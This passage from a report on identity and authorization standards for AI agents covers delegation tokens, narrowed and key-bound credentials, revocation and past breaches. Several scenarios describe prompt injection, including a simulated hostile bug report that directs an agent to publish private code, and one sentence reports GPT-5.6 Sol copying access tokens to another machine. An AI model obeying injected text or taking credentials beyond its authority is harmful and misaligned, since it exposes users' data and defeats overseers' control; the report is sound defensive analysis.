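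In September of that year, Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposed a standard set of fields for an agent's ID token. The token must identify the agent's type, model, provider and running instance, and whoever most recently delegated authority to it. It can also include the whole chain of delegation, which matters when one agent hands work to another. For a contract that needs translating, the chain might be:

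| Step | Who delegates | Who receives | Scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales manager | Assistant | Read mail, read files |
| 2 | Assistant | Research agent | Read files |
| 3 | Research agent | Translation agent | Read files |

The file store checks that it trusts the issuer of each step, that the steps are in chronological order, and that whoever received authority in one step is the one delegating it in the next. It also checks that no step adds a scope, a rule called attenuation. If the translation agent's step included permission to read mail, the store would have to reject the chain, because the research agent never had that permission.

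The chain is optional, however, so a token may name only the research agent as the delegator and omit the manager. Services have to check signatures on individual steps only if they are present. Without them, the store relies on the token's issuer to have recorded the history correctly. Comparing scopes also requires a shared vocabulary, which companies still lack.

Nagabhushanaradhya recommends that the token also include attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of where the agent's software came from and whether anyone has altered it. This could expose software posing as the company's assistant, but it wouldn't help when the unaltered assistant follows instructions in a hostile email.

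The OpenID Foundation paper, which followed in October 2025, sets an agenda for the field but doesn't define a format of its own. South wants companies to manage agents much as they manage employees' accounts, using the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many applications. An experimental extension would give each agent its own record, with owners and group memberships. A company retiring an agent would delete this record, which is meant to remove the agent's identity and permissions everywhere. If the company canceled only the agent's tokens, the agent would stay registered, and someone might be able to use that registration later.

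The paper also describes cases where a token with two names doesn't suit the agent. An agent in a team's chat channel may work for a manager, an intern and a contractor at once, all with different permissions, and South found no popular protocol for this. An agent that operates the sales manager's browser works inside her session and never requests a delegated token. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, such agents would sign their web requests. A website's operator could learn from the signature which company's agent was visiting, but not what the user had allowed it to do.

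### Letting the identity provider decide

In South and colleagues' design, the user decides what her agent may reach. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, give much of that decision to the company. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a compact format for signed statements.) The assistant would connect to the customer database in five steps:

1. The manager logs in to the assistant through the identity provider, which gives the assistant an ID token for her.
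2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the identity provider and names the authorization server for the database it wants to reach.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it signs a short-lived grant that names the manager, the assistant's application and the database's authorization server.
4. The assistant takes the grant to that authorization server, which applies its own rules and issues an access token.
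5. The assistant uses the access token to read the customer record.

The database's operator keeps some control, because its authorization server can refuse the grant or allow less than the assistant requested. The assistant also needs a separate grant for the file store. Before signing a grant, the identity provider can require the manager to log in again more securely. This would bring back the second factor, but asking for it often would defeat the purpose of an assistant that works on its own.

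The draft recommends the method only for applications that can keep a secret of their own, as most hosted assistants can, so a thief who steals only the manager's ID token shouldn't be able to exchange it for grants. The draft also supports optional key-bound tokens.

The proposal does much less to name the agent. The "act" field is optional, and Parecki and colleagues set no rules for how an identity provider should check an actor token or whether it should add the agent's name to the grant. In their example of an AI agent, the grant has no "act" field. It names the user and the client application, so if 300 employees each used a copy of one assistant, the copies could be told apart only by their users.

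Parecki and colleagues warn that the client's identity cannot substitute for the actor's. They leave the rules to a later extension, which would have to prevent a client from combining a genuine user's token with an unrelated agent's token. That combination could make the agent appear to have authority that nobody gave it.

The enterprise-managed authorization extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses this grant to connect an employee's assistant to approved MCP servers at login. When the extension became stable, the MCP project listed Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase as companies whose servers supported it. Slack was still adding support. The identity provider, the client and the server must all support the extension, and it is never on by default. If the server doesn't accept such grants, the assistant can ask the user for consent in the ordinary way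 instead.

### Agents with no user present

Suppose the company also runs an agent every night to find contracts that are about to expire. It makes more sense for the agent to log in as itself than to use the sales manager's refresh token. With her token, the job might stop when she left the company, and the logs would show her doing work she knew nothing about. Model Context Protocol offers a separate extension for agents that log in as themselves, based on OAuth's client credentials grant.

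The agent still has to prove who it is, and with a service account it usually does so with a stored key that someone could steal. Workload identity (a workload is a running program) is meant to avoid the need for that key. South describes one widely known version, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), and SPIRE, the software that issues its identities. The company's infrastructure establishes which program is running and gives it a signed, short-lived identity document, which the system replaces automatically. The program and the service it calls can use these documents to authenticate each other, so neither needs a permanent API key.

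In the reach calculation, this reduces K(s), the usable credentials stored in each system, because one fewer key is kept in a file. It doesn't change D(c), the systems the nightly agent can open directly. The agent isn't acting for a user, so P(u) drops out and leaves P(a) ∩ T. If an administrator lets the agent read every contract, no user's permissions narrow that access.

SPIFFE works best inside one organization, because a company can confirm what is running on its own machines, but a supplier that receives a request from the agent can't see them. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is developing common rules for how programs identify themselves across different systems. South is also concerned that a workload identity shows what a program is but not how it behaves, which also matters for an agent. South thinks details such as the agent's model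 and capabilities would let services treat riskier agents more cautiously.

### Drafts, extensions and NIST's questions

| Proposal | Whom the credential names | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | The user and, if included, the agent | Published OAuth extension |
| Authenticated delegation | The user and the agent, in linked tokens | Research paper, January 2025 |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | The agent and whoever last delegated to it | One author's proposal, September 2025 |
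| Agent records in SCIM | The agent, in a directory record | Experimental draft as of October 2025 |
| Identity assertion grant | The user and the application; the agent is optional | IETF working group draft, May 2026 |
| Enterprise-managed authorization | The same as the identity assertion grant | Stable, optional MCP extension |

Some of these proposals are less settled than their labels suggest. OpenID Connect for Agents is numbered version 1.0 and subtitled a standard extension, but South listed it among the proposals a month later, in a paper Nagabhushanaradhya co-authored. Enterprise-managed authorization is stable as an MCP extension, but the grant it uses is still a draft that the IETF can change. The May 21 revision was due to expire on November 22, 2026, since IETF drafts expire after six months unless they are renewed or replaced.

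NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked industry basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity has to include, whether that identity should last longer than one task, and how companies should issue and revoke agents' keys. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a session announcement for the Identiverse conference. NIST plans to follow the paper with a demonstration project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence.

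The center has since published a summary of the comments. According to the project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center will release further material and review feedback as it goes, without a fixed comment period. NIST also began a series of blog posts. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed in late October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Between the two posts, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse in online systems generally.

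None of these proposals is a standard, so a company that wants to give its agents identities now has to choose among unfinished drafts and individual vendors' formats. South reports limited interoperability between vendors' systems, so an agent that uses several may need a separate identity in each.

### Does a name tell a service enough?

South, Nagabhushanaradhya, and Parecki and colleagues all want to extend the standards companies already use. They would give each agent its own identity, with an owner, its own permissions and a date when its access ends. Companies already have tested software for OAuth and OpenID Connect, and staff who know how to run it. South expects that if every vendor invented its own system, companies would repeat the same integration work and end up with several security models, each with its own weaknesses. A separate identity also makes an agent easier to stop,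 because an administrator can suspend the sales manager's agent without locking her out of her email.

The opposing view is that identifying an agent does little to show whether anyone wants its next action. A valid token shows the file store that the company's real assistant is calling on the manager's behalf, but the token is just as valid if a customer's email has tricked the assistant into opening a contract. The operating system at Tymshare could also identify the program that was overwriting the billing records. When GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine at OpenAI, the problem was what the agent did, not uncertainty about which agent did it.

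Supporters of agent identity concede much of this. South recommends guardrails, which are checks on what an agent does with its access. For example, a company might let an agent query the customer database but mask personal details before they reach the model. South and colleagues likewise rely on formal limits on resources to contain a tricked agent.

Some designs try to record what the user wants as well as who she is. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs an instruction for a purchase and later signs her approval of the items in the cart. If she authorized the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the second approval itself, but only if the purchase meets her conditions exactly. A shop can then verify that she wanted it, because the purchase has a price and a list of items to compare with her instruction. But if the sales manager tells her assistant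 to help with her mail, no software can mechanically check whether a particular reply is what she meant.

Even so, naming the agent can prevent some harm without anyone having to judge the user's wishes. A file store could refuse every deletion when the token names an agent, and the manager could still delete files herself. The rule would work equally well whether a hostile email or an honest misunderstanding led the agent to attempt the deletion, but the store couldn't apply it if the token named only the manager.

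That approach fails when the unwanted action looks the same as the agent's normal work. If the assistant answers customers' questions about their contracts, a rule based on its identity would permit both the answer the manager wants and a leak to the wrong customer. For jobs like this, the skeptics are right that better identification doesn't solve the main problem.

### More authority for the identity provider

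A more direct objection to enterprise-managed authorization is that it lets the identity provider decide what agents can reach, which seems perverse if too much authority already runs through that provider.

South and colleagues raised part of this objection against their own design. An identity provider that handles every agent's logins can track each agent across services and build a detailed profile of its behavior, and so of its user's. They call this a potential "single point of surveillance". Under Parecki and colleagues' draft, services rely on grants signed by the identity provider, so someone who stole its signing key could forge grants in any employee's name. The Storm-0558 intruders used a stolen signing key in a similar way, forging login tokens to read email at many organizations.

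But much of that danger already exists. The draft applies only to services that trust the same identity provider for single sign-on, so someone who controlled the provider could log in to those services as any employee even without the new grants. The grants would make access faster and bulk copying of data easier, but they would expose few, if any, additional applications to the intruder.

The objection is stronger in ordinary use, when nobody has broken into the identity provider. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 12 approved MCP servers. If employees choose their own servers and connect three each on average, their assistants have 3,000 connections. If an administrator instead approves all 12 servers for everyone, the total reaches 12,000 once everyone has logged in. No employee asked for the extra 9,000 connections, and an assistant that follows instructions in a hostile email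 can now reach four times as many servers on average.

The administrator can avoid this by approving only the three servers each group needs, since the identity provider can vary access by an employee's group and role. But that takes more thought than approving everything, and the extension's main attraction is that people find their tools already connected.

The reply to the objection is that when employees approve connections one by one, the company has no central record of them and so can't manage them. If the assistant's vendor were breached, the administrator would have to find 3,000 grants at different services. With enterprise-managed authorization, she could block the assistant once at the identity provider. She could also cut off a departing employee's assistant without having to remember which servers it used.

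Central revocation is slower than its supporters suggest. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* says it takes effect immediately. The identity provider can refuse new grants at once, but, as in ordinary OAuth, an access token already issued normally works until it expires. In Parecki and colleagues' examples, a grant lasts five minutes and an access token lasts 24 hours. If an assistant renewed a 24-hour token once a day and an administrator blocked the assistant at a random moment, the token would work for another 12 hours on average. A service can set a shorter lifetime.

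The central record is also incomplete. It can show that the identity provider let the assistant connect to the customer database on Monday, but not which customers' records the assistant opened. Only the database's own logs might show that. And the identity provider cannot control connections that bypass it, such as those made with an API key that an employee has pasted into a configuration file.

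Despite these gaps, the reply is stronger than the objection for a company that already uses single sign-on, as long as its administrators approve servers according to people's jobs. The company gains a practical way to stop a misbehaving assistant, and an intruder in the identity provider gains little they didn't already have.

The privacy concern is harder to dismiss, especially for people who log in with a personal account from a company like Google or Facebook and have no say in how it keeps records. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as an alternative. These are signed statements that a user or agent holds and can show to a service without always going through one identity provider, so no single company has to see every login. But developers would have to rebuild the token renewal and revocation that OpenID Connect already supports, and administrators would lose some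 of the central control that makes it easy to shut an agent off.

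## Proposals that narrow, bind and revoke credentials

A token that names both the sales manager and her assistant can still give the assistant access to six years of mail. Other proposals limit what the agent, an attacker who misleads it by email, or a thief can do with the credential. They narrow the permission, tie the token to a secret key, or shorten how long the token keeps working after someone cancels it. Each creates more work, which is probably one reason companies still issue broad tokens.

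### Permission for one contract

An ordinary OAuth scope covers a kind of action across a whole service, such as reading files. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023, lets an application describe the permission it wants in more detail. For the renewal brief, the assistant's request might look like this in simplified form:

```
{
  "type":       "company_files",
  "actions":    ["read"],
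  "identifier": "contract 4471"
}
```

If the authorization server grants this, the file store should refuse everything except contract 4471. A hostile email could still cause the assistant to request a salary file, but the request would fail.

But the assistant has to know which contract it needs before it can request access. With mail, most of the work is finding the right thread, and searching for it normally requires permission to read the whole mailbox. Each service also has to define and enforce its own types of permission, so the manager's company can't add them to a mail product that lacks them.

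In their October 2026 paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues describe the same problem for a coding agent. A token that can only read one GitHub repository is enough to summarize its open issues. But the owner's next task, fixing a failing build, requires permission to write code, and the one after that may involve another repository. GitHub already lets an app obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions, so the harder part is choosing the right token for each task.

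A narrow permission can also become broad again inside the service that receives it. To open a contract, the file store's web server may call a storage system and a virus scanner, which often accept any request the web server sends. Transaction tokens, a design from the IETF's OAuth working group, instead tie these internal calls to a short-lived signed record of the original request. The web server exchanges the assistant's access token for a record stating that the manager's assistant is reading contract 4471, and each internal system checks the calls it receives against that record. An intruder in the virus scanner would then find short-lived records, each valid for one contract, instead of a service account that can open every file.

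Transaction tokens could also help when a company runs its own MCP server that now reaches the customer database through one broad account. But they work only among systems that trust the same issuer, usually inside one organization, and developers have to change each of those systems to check the tokens.

### From ten resources to one

Suppose the manager can read and edit ten resources: mail, contracts, customer records, her calendar, the price list, the sales forecast, team chat, expense claims, product plans and staff reviews. She has 20 permissions if we count each pair of a resource and an action as one. The assistant needs three for the brief. The contract is in German, so the assistant passes it to a translation helper, which needs one permission.

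| Request | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant: read mail, contracts and customer records | The manager's 20 permissions | Allowed, because she has all three |
| Helper: read contracts | The assistant's 3 permissions | Allowed, because the assistant has it |
| Helper: read contracts and the price list | The assistant's 3 permissions | Refused, because the assistant can't read the price list |
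| Helper: edit contracts | The assistant's 3 permissions | Refused, because the assistant can only read them |

The manager could take both of the actions refused in the last two rows. The helper can't, because each party can request only a subset of the permissions held by the party before it. If U, A and H are the permissions of the user, the assistant and the helper, the two successful checks show that H ⊆ A ⊆ U. This narrowing, called attenuation, also applies to time, so if the assistant's authority ends at eleven o'clock, the helper's must end by then too.

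The helper also can't pick up a service account key from an old mail attachment, because it can't read mail, though the assistant still can. Access to "contracts" may still cover 2,500 files, so the company would have to combine attenuation with a detailed request to limit the helper to one contract.

South describes two ways to make the check. In the first, the assistant asks the authorization server for a narrower token through token exchange. This keeps policy in one place and simplifies revocation, but it adds a delay at every handoff. In the second, the assistant narrows the token without contacting the server, which the Macaroons and Biscuits token formats allow.

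A Macaroon uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a code that nobody can produce without the key. The issuer uses its secret key k to sign the original token t with the code s₀ = HMAC(k, t). To add a restriction c₁, such as "contracts only", the assistant computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). It gives the helper t, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. The helper can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove c₁ without s₀, which it can't work out from s₁. The file store, which shares k with the issuer, recomputes the codes and enforces every restriction. Biscuits use public-key signatures instead, so a service can check them without holding the issuer's secret.

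*Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) favors these formats but reports that no major identity provider supports either one natively. Kolhe, who works for Okta, is well placed to know. Kolhe adds that companies can apply the same principles with existing OAuth systems, including narrowing a token offline. This seems to contradict Kolhe's own statement that nobody can restrict an ordinary OAuth token after it is issued without going back to the authorization server. Token exchange is still the practical choice for most companies.

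### Authority without an identity

Macaroons and Biscuits draw on the older idea of capabilities, the remedy Norm Hardy proposed for the compiler at Tymshare. In South's summary of the model, possession of the token is proof of authority. Advocates of capabilities think a service often doesn't need to identify the requester.

The argument starts from the confused deputy problem. A file store that checks only the requester's name will open any file the assistant is allowed to read, even if a hostile email supplied the title. With capabilities, a title alone opens nothing, because the reference to a file is also the permission to read it. The manager can give the translation helper access to one file by handing over its reference, without an administrator first creating an account for the helper.

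Advocates also say that rules against sharing access achieve little, because an assistant forbidden to share its access with a helper can still open files for the helper and pass on the contents. They would rather make it easy to share narrow access than ban sharing and have agents share whole accounts.

The usual objections to capabilities are that a thief can use a copied one and that the owner can't easily revoke it. Miller and colleagues answered the second objection in 2003 by proposing that the owner hand over a forwarding object, which passes requests to the real capability and can be switched off later. But the forwarding object must be reachable for every request, so this approach loses the advantage of working offline. South considers offline revocation and compatibility with existing web standards open problems.

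The two camps are closer than they appear. An OAuth token that is limited to one contract and identifies the agent does most of what a capability does, and using it leaves a useful log entry.

### A budget for authority

Elastic least privilege is meant to let an agent's permissions change as its work does. Parkinson and colleagues set out a design and a research agenda, but they have not tested the design on any agent. Their worked example is a short simulation with numbers they picked to make the behavior visible, and they say it should not be read as an empirical result.

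In the design, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and borrows others when it needs them, within limits set by its owner. Each borrowed permission has a price per minute, which the agent pays from a budget that refills over time. When the loan expires or the budget runs out, the agent loses the permission. The software that issues the credentials enforces these rules, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The model sees the prices and can choose a cheaper way to do the job.

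In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The price also rises as the agent approaches a combination that the company forbids outright: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something outside. If the agent already has a fraction φ of that combination, the design multiplies the price by 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. An agent that has two can't buy the third.

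Suppose an agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted text, and has to fix a program in a public code repository. The charge for reading the code is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a way to send information out, so the charge for reading and writing together is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The simulated agent reads for six minutes, then reads and writes for six more. Repeated requests raise the second charge to 14 units a minute, so the total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

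The simulation also includes an attack, in which a hostile bug report contains instructions for the agent to collect its owner's private code and publish it. The agent gets permission to read eight of 48 private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before its budget runs out. It tries twice to publish the code, and the issuer refuses both times because publishing would complete the forbidden combination. By the second attempt, the agent no longer has permission to read the repositories, but the rule still counts it as holding sensitive data because it has already seen the code.

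The ban on the combination therefore stopped the simulated theft, while the budget only limited how much the agent could read. An agent can copy a repository in seconds, so eleven minutes is plenty of time. Parkinson and colleagues prove that the budget caps total extra authority over time, whatever the model does. With their settings, an agent that starts an hour with a full budget of 600 units and gains 5 a minute can use at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 in that hour, unless the owner approves more. That is enough for at most 15 read permissions held for the whole hour, and fewer at the higher rates. They acknowledge that the cap limits exposure but not harm.

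The proof assumes that all of the agent's access goes through the issuer. A database password in an old email would break this assumption, which the paper calls the most demanding of its four.

The sales manager's brief would pass the test because the assistant reads a customer's email and a contract but reports only to her. If she asks it to answer customers' questions about their contracts, the job needs all three parts of the forbidden combination, and the issuer would refuse. Parkinson and colleagues suggest either having the owner approve an exception for each use or having a trusted process clean the material before a separate session uses it. Exceptions bring back the approval prompts the design is meant to reduce. Cleaning the material requires software that can reliably remove hostile instructions from text, which is close to the original problem.

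It is also uncertain whether models would respond to prices. In the separate October 2026 experiment on tool choice, labeling each tool with a cost mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, and adding an instruction helped more, but the models had no budget to spend. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer less privilege, agents that see prices, and agents whose budget is enforced.

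### Tokens that work only with a key

Narrow permissions limit what a stolen token opens. A key-bound token is meant to be useless to the thief in the first place. The main OAuth method is called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), and it works like this:

1. The assistant's software creates a pair of matching keys, one private and one public.
2. When it asks for a token, it signs the request with the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
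3. With each later request, the software sends the token and a fresh signed proof that includes the time, the web address and the type of request.
4. The file store checks the proof and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint.

A thief who finds the token in a log file can't produce the proof in step 3. A copied proof is valid only for one address and a short time. South notes that FAPI, a security profile for services such as bank transfers, already requires DPoP or a similar method to bind tokens to their sender.

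The protection depends on where the software keeps the private key. If the key is in a file next to the token, a thief can steal both. Secure hardware can prevent the key from being copied, although an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to make the hardware sign requests. The file store also has to reject the token when the proof is missing, so the protection doesn't work with a service that accepts only bearer tokens.

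Key binding does not help when the agent itself is misled. If a customer's email leads the assistant to open a confidential contract, the assistant's own software signs the request, and the file store receives a valid proof from the rightful holder.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, tries to combine key binding with narrow permissions. It is modeled on passkeys, which replace passwords with a key that a person's device keeps for one website. The browser decides which site may use the key, so a fake login page gets nothing. An agent can't use a passkey by itself because each login needs a gesture from a person, such as a fingerprint.

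In Ganesan's design, a separate program keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service, and the model never handles them. For the sales manager, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Her phone shows her a mandate in plain language. It might let the assistant read contracts until Friday and require her approval before it sends mail. She signs it with her own passkey.
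2. The assistant asks to read a contract. The software that runs the model supplies the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't name a false one.
3. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs it.
4. The file store checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived key-bound token.
5. When the assistant wants to send mail, her phone shows that specific action. Her approval covers it once and can't be reused.

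Each signature also includes a counter that must go up. If the file store receives the same number twice, it revokes the key because someone may have cloned it. The assistant can pass work to a helper only if the mandate allows it, and the helper's mandate must be a subset of the assistant's. The authenticator reports how well the hardware protects the keys, on a scale from 0 to 3. A company could require level 2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes software.

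Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements of its speed or of how people cope with it, and the security analysis is informal. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked the hardware for a signature, so the design relies on a software check that an intruder with administrator rights could defeat. For services that don't support the new method, a broker would obtain ordinary tokens and keep them away from the model, but those tokens would lack the new method's protections.

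Ganesan also concedes that hostile text can lead an assistant to misuse whatever the mandate permits. If the mandate covers all the manager's contracts, an email can still direct the assistant to the wrong one. The approval in step 5 might stop the assistant from mailing out that contract, if the manager notices what is in the message.

### How long a canceled credential keeps working

NIST completed its guidelines on protecting tokens, IR 8587, in September 2026. They focus on protecting the keys that sign tokens, limiting how providers use those keys, and making sure services verify tokens before granting access. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, reports that they also cover token lifetimes, revocation and the reuse of stolen tokens, and divide the work between cloud providers and their customers. The guidelines are written for US federal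 agencies and the companies that serve them, though one author says businesses can use them too.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a public draft, recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour. A provider should use one signing key for at most 30 days if the key serves many customers, three months if it serves one, and a year if it is kept on an organization's own premises. Refresh tokens may last longer than access tokens. When software uses them with no person present, as a nightly agent would, the provider should watch for signs of theft and register the devices that may use them. The draft also recommends revocation and key binding "where possible".

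Suppose an agent's token lasts an hour and keeps working until it expires, even after an administrator cancels the agent's access. If the administrator cancels at a random moment, the token has 30 minutes left on average, and whoever holds it can copy 1,800 files in that time at one file a second.

| Token lifetime | Average time it still works | Files copied in that time | Renewals in an eight-hour day |
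|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 43,200 | 1 at most |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1,800 | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 150 | 96 |

Shorter token lifetimes require more renewals. If 1,000 employees each have an assistant connected to three services, with one token per service, five-minute tokens mean 864,000 renewals a day. Short lifetimes also make the company more dependent on its authorization server, because every assistant stops within five minutes if the server fails. South thinks time-based expiry is poorly suited to fast agents and suggests limiting the number of operations instead. A token limited to 20 reads exposes at most 20 files, however quickly someone uses it, but the service has to count the reads.

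The alternative is to leave the lifetime unchanged and tell applications when to stop accepting a token or session. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardizes how these messages are sent, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages for events such as a canceled session or a changed credential. When an administrator cuts off the assistant at the identity provider, the provider sends a signed message to each subscribed application, and the application ends the access. A newer proposal, OpenID Provider Commands, lets the provider order an application to end a user's session instead of only reporting an event.

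Signals work only if the identity provider sends them and the application acts on them. The specifications became final in 2025, but that doesn't show how many applications use them. In its December 2025 draft, NIST asked reviewers how available and widely adopted controls such as revocation were in government systems, so the agency presumably lacked good figures. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" and says an OpenID Foundation working group is still trying to achieve consistent support. A company that wants to rely on signals has to check whether each of its applications acts on them.

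Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, suggests that security teams measure the real delay in revocation as the time between canceling an account and the last request that still succeeds. Wes also reports that a US government team testing two organizations' defenses found that neither had mature procedures for revoking stolen tokens. In one case, the testers had used a stolen refresh token to create a new application credential, which still worked after the organization responded. This is a second-hand account in a commercial newsletter, but it fits how OAuth works, since canceling a token doesn't cancel other credentials created with it.

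Tokens that agents narrow offline are the hardest to revoke. If the manager cuts off the assistant, the translation helper's Macaroon still carries a valid chain of codes, so the file store will accept it unless it checks a list of canceled tokens. Checking that list on every request would bring back the delay that the offline format avoids.

NIST's guidelines also focus on digitally signed tokens and largely don't cover static API keys, the most common credential among open-source MCP servers. Co-author Ryan Galluzzo said in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that security experts must still work out how tokens should handle delegation to agents and when an agent's request should go to a person.

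### What approval prompts cost

Several of these designs leave some decisions to a person. Ganesan's authenticator sends risky actions to the manager's phone, and elastic least privilege refers decisions to the owner when the budget runs out. South warns of consent fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they approve them by reflex. In South's example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, and the agent makes hundreds of separate changes in seconds. Approving 300 changes at five seconds each would take the analyst 25 minutes.

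South offers no data on how people behave, and the other papers offer little. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts were harmful, users who approved 930 could have refused all ten harmful ones or none. To find out, researchers would have to deliberately include harmful requests and count how many users approve.

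The proposals try to ask people for approval less often. South suggests that an administrator set limits in advance on spending or types of data, and that only unusual requests go to a person. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, the issuer combines the misled agent's 22 requests into one, so the owner sees that an agent meant to summarize bug reports is asking for access to 22 private repositories. The researchers also want the issuer to write the explanation the owner reads, since hostile text may control the agent's own account.

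The sales manager could easily refuse that request, but a prompt to send one customer one contract would look like a dozen others she had approved that day, and she would have to open the attachment to see that it was the wrong contract. Ganesan calls for studies with real users, as do Parkinson and colleagues, who would measure how long each decision takes and how often people approve a malicious request.

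## Would the proposals have changed the breaches?

Nobody has tested these designs against a real intrusion. A rougher check is to go through the breach reports and consider what a single change would have done in each case. The answers below are inferences about what might have happened, and a careful reader could reach different conclusions about several of them.

Ganesan made a similar comparison for the Agent Authenticator and judged that it would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two. Ganesan describes these judgments as qualitative. The good result isn't surprising, because all five incidents involved coding agents or developers' credentials, the problems the design addresses. The eight breaches below are a harder test because most of them didn't begin with either.

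### Eight breaches and six properties

Each column in the table supposes that the companies involved had adopted one property properly and changed nothing else:

- **Administrator approval:** no employee can give an outside application access without an administrator's agreement.
- **Narrow permissions:** each account or token opens only what its job requires.
- **Short lifetime:** tokens last an hour, the passwords and keys that software uses last a day, and people's passwords last a year.
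- **Key binding:** a token works only with a secret key held by whoever obtained it.
- **Named agent:** a credential identifies the software as well as the user.
- **Fast revocation:** a canceled credential stops working everywhere within minutes.

"Stopped" means that this route would probably have failed. The attacker might still have found another.

| Breach | Administrator approval | Narrow permissions | Short lifetime | Key binding | Named agent | Fast revocation |
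|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged Microsoft tokens, 2023 | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Okta's support system, 2023 | No difference | No difference | Stopped | Limited | No difference | No difference |
| Cloudflare, November 2023 | No difference | Limited | Stopped | Limited | No difference | No difference |
| Microsoft's test application, 2024 | No difference | Stopped | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
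| Snowflake customers, 2024 | No difference | Limited | Limited | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | No difference | Limited | No difference | Limited | No difference | No difference |
| Phone calls, January 2026 | No difference | Limited | No difference | No difference | No difference | Limited |
| Vercel, 2026 | Stopped | Limited | No difference | Limited | No difference | No difference |

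Narrow permissions would have helped in six of the eight breaches, more than any other property. Naming the agent would have helped in none, but these breaches are an unfair test of it because people with stolen credentials carried out all eight. In the demonstration against GitHub's MCP server, hostile text misled a working agent instead. Key binding would not have helped there, but naming the agent would at least have let GitHub apply stricter rules to it than to its owner.

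The table also leaves out attacks that one of these properties prevented, because nobody writes a breach report about them.

Some of the entries for key binding are harsh because it does not stop an attacker who logs in with someone else's credentials. The January callers did this with passwords and codes that employees had given them, so the identity provider would have bound the new tokens to the callers' own devices. The same goes for the thieves who had Snowflake passwords. Passkeys would have helped in both cases, but they change how people log in, not how tokens work.

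Short lifetimes help most with credentials that someone has saved and forgotten, such as the four that Cloudflare missed and the password to Okta's support account. Replacing those credentials daily would have made the stolen copies useless unless the thief used them within a day.

At Microsoft, the attackers took over an application with enough authority to approve new applications for itself. A rule requiring approval wouldn't have stopped them, and they could presumably have registered their own keys. The application should have had less access in the first place.

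Fast revocation would have helped little in most of the breaches because companies were usually slow to notice what they needed to revoke. Okta took more than two weeks after its first warning to find the compromised account, and Cloudflare didn't know that its four credentials still needed revoking. Fast revocation could have helped more with the January calls, because a company that spotted the caller had to end sessions in one application after another while data might still have been being copied.

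### Vercel: one setting and an unexplained step

The case for administrator approval is strongest in the Vercel breach. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee connect an office agent with "Allow All" permissions. Under a stricter setting, an administrator would have had to review the request, which was for access to everything in a work account by a consumer product that Vercel had never bought. Most administrators would probably refuse that, but they might approve a polished business product that required nearly as much access, and many companies did approve Drift.

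Narrower permissions would have helped too, but it is hard to say how much, because Vercel (2026) doesn't explain how the attacker got from the employee's Google account into the Vercel account. If the attacker found something useful in mail or files, a token that could only create presentations would have stopped the attack. If the attacker also used Context.ai's stolen support account, as Hudson Rock suspects, blocking the employee's grant might not have been enough.

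Naming the agent would have changed little, because Google could already identify the application. Once the problem was known, Vercel published the application's identifier so that administrators elsewhere could search their own systems for it and find other possible victims. To prevent the theft, a company would have had to write a rule restricting that application, and a company that had considered the application that carefully would probably have blocked it altogether.

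The revocation entry is the most debatable. Faster revocation doesn't help a company that doesn't know its tokens were stolen, and Context.ai didn't realize this until April. Canceling every user's tokens as a precaution when it found the intruder in March might well have stopped the attack, depending on when the attacker first used the employee's token, but ordinary OAuth revocation would have been fast enough for that.

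### Salesloft Drift: where the keys are

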